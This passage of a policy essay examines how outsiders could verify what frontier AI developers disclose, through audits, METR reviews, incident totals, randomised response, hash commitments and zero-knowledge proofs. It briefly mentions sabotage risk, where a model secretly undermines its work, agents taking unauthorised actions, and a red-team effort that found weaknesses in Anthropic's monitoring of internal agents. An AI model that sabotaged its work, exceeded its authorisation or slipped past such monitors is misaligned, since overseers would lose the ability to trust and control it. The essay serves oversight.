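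They would have developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changes significantly. For companies unwilling to answer every question, they suggest starting with four:

1. Which worrying behaviours do you monitor for, and how would you respond to them?
2. How do the models' abilities differ from those of your public models?
3. What safety measures do you have in place?
4. What share of changes to your training process does a human expert review, and how?

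The second answer would help forecasters most, since they now estimate the gap between internal and public models from rumours and a few remembered cases. But the developer would have to give only a broad description, in wording it chose. The fourth answer would be a number that outsiders could follow over time. If a company reported that experts reviewed 90% of changes in one quarter and 40% two quarters later (invented figures), forecasters would have good evidence that AI was taking over its research.

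The short list of four favours questions that place little burden on companies, so it leaves out some of the most informative ones. It omits the share of computing devoted to internal models, which Charnock and colleagues argue would improve predictions of what those models can do, and reports of recent internal incidents, which they argue would show how often the risks materialise.

They also acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to check a company's answers, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement would stay on record and could later be exposed. The risk of exposure deters a company only if someone is likely to compare the statement with the facts.

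### Auditors who see the evidence

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. In 2026 Illinois passed the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

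*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors examine training processes, records of decisions and the inner workings of models, and interview staff. To protect secrets, some auditors might read the most sensitive documents only on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary or redacted version stating what the auditors examined, what they concluded and how sure they were.

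Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of companies. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors have more access to unpublished evidence and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

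A forecaster needs to know how deep an audit was because this affects how easily an unsafe company could pass. Suppose 90% of safe companies and 60% of unsafe ones pass a superficial audit. A pass then raises the probability that a company is safe from 50% to 60%. If only 20% of unsafe companies pass a deeper audit, and safe companies still pass at the same rate, a pass raises it from 50% to 82%.

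Much of that gain disappears if the company can hire several auditors and publish only the best result. With three deep audits whose errors are independent, an unsafe company has a 49% chance of passing at least one, and a single published pass raises the probability of safety to only 67%. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favorable audit. They also propose disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, because an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

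METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has carried out reviews of this kind. Anthropic gave it existing internal documents and answered its questions for a review of the company's report on *sabotage risk*, the danger that a model might secretly undermine the work it does. METR's reviewers saw more of the report than the public did, and they broadly agreed that the risk was very low, though not with every part of the argument. According to Charnock and colleagues, a METR researcher later spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment.

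A reviewer who has read both the full and redacted versions of a report can also say publicly whether anything removed would have weakened its conclusion. Outsiders cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a security detail or a failed test. The reviewer's statement is more useful than a general assurance that the redactions were reasonable, because a company might have a good security reason to remove a paragraph that undermines its case.

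California's law provides a weaker check. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. New York has a similar rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An investigator could therefore expose an improper redaction later, but until then forecasters have only the company's explanation.

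METR's access also depends on the companies' consent. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information. If a company can stop a review before it is published, a forecaster should treat a missing review like any other silence from the company.

### Totals without the cases

Regulators can publish totals when individual reports would reveal too much. Totals protect identities best when many organisations contribute to them. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, a total of two incidents may identify a company to anyone who has read the news, and the regulator may respond by publishing even less.

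California will produce two totals that forecasters can compare. The first covers incidents that the state's emergency office has reviewed, mostly reported by developers. The second, from the attorney general, covers reports from employees whom the law protects as whistleblowers. If the first total is zero and the second is 12, developers may be missing or withholding problems that their staff consider serious. Because the totals cover somewhat different things, such a gap would justify further investigation, but forecasters could not use it to measure the probability that an incident is reported.

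Incident totals are more useful if the developer also publishes how much it searched, because a count can rise just from more searching. If it found 5 unauthorised actions by its agents in 1 million tasks one quarter and 15 in 3 million the next, outsiders could see that the rate stayed the same. Publishing the number of tasks reviewed would reveal little to a rival or an attacker.

Sometimes holders will not confess even to a regulator. *Randomised response*, a survey method that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, lets them answer without incriminating themselves. In one version, a regulator asks 40 pathogen laboratories whether anything dangerous escaped last year. Each laboratory privately rolls a die. It says yes if it rolls a 1 or a 2, whatever the truth, and otherwise answers honestly.

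Suppose that 22 laboratories say yes. If *x* laboratories really had an escape, they all say yes, and so do about a third of the other 40 − *x*:

*x* + (40 − *x*)/3 = 22, which gives *x* = 13

No laboratory has admitted to an escape, because about 9 of the 22 said yes only because of the die. The estimate is imprecise, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 19. With 400 laboratories and 220 positive answers, the estimate would be 130 and the plausible range about 107 to 153. With five AI developers, the method would be nearly useless. It also fails if laboratories that had an escape say no, and nobody can catch them doing so.

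### Publishing later

Some evidence is dangerous only for a while. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline matters because the maker knows that delay will not keep the flaw secret. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar approach for some facts about internal models, such as which public models they are related to. Auditors and regulators would learn these facts immediately, and the public would learn them after a short delay.

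For forecasters, a fixed publication delay is much better than one the company chooses. If every incident becomes public exactly a year after it happens, outsiders have a complete record up to a year ago and can extend the trend. If incidents double every eight months, the latest published rate is too low by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, but forecasters can see the earlier growth and correct for it. If the company decides when to publish each incident, the worst may come out last, which would make the correction too small.

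Very late disclosure doesn't help a planner who has to decide now, but it still gives forecasters the kind of feedback that taught Jin and colleagues' subjects to interpret silence correctly. This is especially true if a government opens its files on a random sample of old projects every year.

### Fingerprints of unpublished documents

A holder that delays publishing a document can use a *cryptographic commitment* to show that it did not edit the document in the meantime. The holder puts the document through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing one comma would produce a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the string or create a second document that matches it. When the holder releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that it is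 the original.

The idea is older than computers. In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a string of letters, *ceiiinosssttuv*, and two years later he revealed the Latin sentence whose letters he had sorted to make it. This let him prove that he had made the discovery by 1676 without giving it away at the time.

A short or predictable document needs extra protection. If a company commits to a test score between 0 and 100, an outsider can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. The company therefore has to add a long random number to the document before hashing it, and release that number later with the score.

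Anthropic used this method when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Many of the software flaws that the model had found were still unfixed, so the company published hashes of the details and promised to reveal them once fixes were available. At first the hashes proved very little, because outsiders couldn't tell from a hash whether the hidden text described a serious flaw. As the company releases the details, outsiders can check that it had them in April and count the hashes it never explains.

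A company that makes commitments can still choose which evidence to reveal. It could commit to one document that calls its system safe and another that calls it dangerous, then reveal whichever suits it. Outsiders can guard against this by insisting that the company publish a numbered list of commitments and reveal every one by a fixed date. In the earlier example, a developer ran ten tests and published four passes. If it had committed to each test plan before running the test, outsiders would have known there were ten tests and noticed that six results were missing. They still could not have known whether the developer had run other tests without committing to them, or whether the results it revealed were true.

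### Proving one fact about a warhead

Arms control inspectors need to confirm that an object a country offers for dismantling is a real nuclear warhead, but the country cannot let them see how it is built. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to meet both needs using a *zero-knowledge proof*, in which one side convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

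The inspectors first need a warhead that they trust to be genuine, perhaps one they choose at random from a deployed missile. To test whether the offered object is identical to it, they send a beam of neutrons through each object into a set of detectors. The pattern of neutrons that get through would reveal the design, so the country secretly loads each detector beforehand with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total.

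In an invented example with three detectors, the agreed total is 1,000:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret starting count | 700 | 350 | 580 |
| Neutrons through a genuine warhead | 300 | 650 | 420 |
| Total the inspectors see | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Neutrons through a fake | 300 | 800 | 420 |
| Total the inspectors see | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

If the warhead is genuine, the inspectors see only the number they expected and some random variation, neither of which reveals anything about its design. A fake produces a visible difference from that number.

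The country might try to cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake, so it has to prepare two sets of detectors with the same starting counts. The inspectors then randomly choose which set to use on the trusted warhead and which to use on the offered object. If the country has prepared one set for a fake, the inspectors have a 50% chance of using that set on the trusted warhead and seeing the mismatch. The chance of escaping detection falls to about 3% after five rounds and about 0.1% after ten.

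The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. Two years later, members of the team tested the method on arrangements of metal cubes and could tell patterns apart without recording what the patterns were.

The inspectors learn that one object matches another, but not how many warheads the country has hidden. Forecasters would need other evidence as well to estimate the size of the arsenal. The method also needs a trusted original for comparison. A developer might one day use similar mathematics to prove that it is running the model the auditors tested. It could not prove the model safe by comparison, because no trusted example of a safe AI system exists.

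### Penalties and protected reports

All these arrangements depend on people inside the organisation noticing problems and recording them. Critics of disclosure laws object that penalties discourage this. Suppose a company has 100 near misses a year. If a report could lead to a fine, staff record 40 of them and the company reports a quarter of those, so the regulator hears of 10. If reports carry no penalty, staff record 70 and the company reports 80% of those, so the regulator hears of 56. Charnock and colleagues also note that a company under pressure to publish information about its internal governance may avoid examining that governance too closely.

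Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way after misreading the same kind of instruction. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing them. The FAA may not use the reports to punish a pilot unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten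 days will usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else.

Anyone can search the resulting database, which gives outsiders detailed accounts of near misses that no accident record would contain. Forecasters can use these accounts to learn how accidents might happen, but they need another source to learn how often they happen. Reporting is voluntary, and NASA warns users that the number of reports on a problem does not show how common the problem is.

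Aviation's practice of removing names from incident reports would be harder to apply to AI. A pilot is one of many thousands, but there are only a few AI developers, so outsiders could often guess which one had an incident. Pilots also report their own mistakes to avoid losing their licences, while an AI company would be reporting on behalf of shareholders who might prefer silence.

Legislators can separate the penalty for having an incident from the penalty for hiding one. California mostly does this already, because it fines developers for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself. But the state can also fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, and an honest report might reveal that it did. Exempting promptly reported near misses from that fine would reduce the financial risk of reporting honestly.

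The state could also make concealment more expensive. Merken and Scarcella report a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will discover a hidden incident, the expected fine is at most $100,000, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue and probably much less than a damaging headline would cost it.
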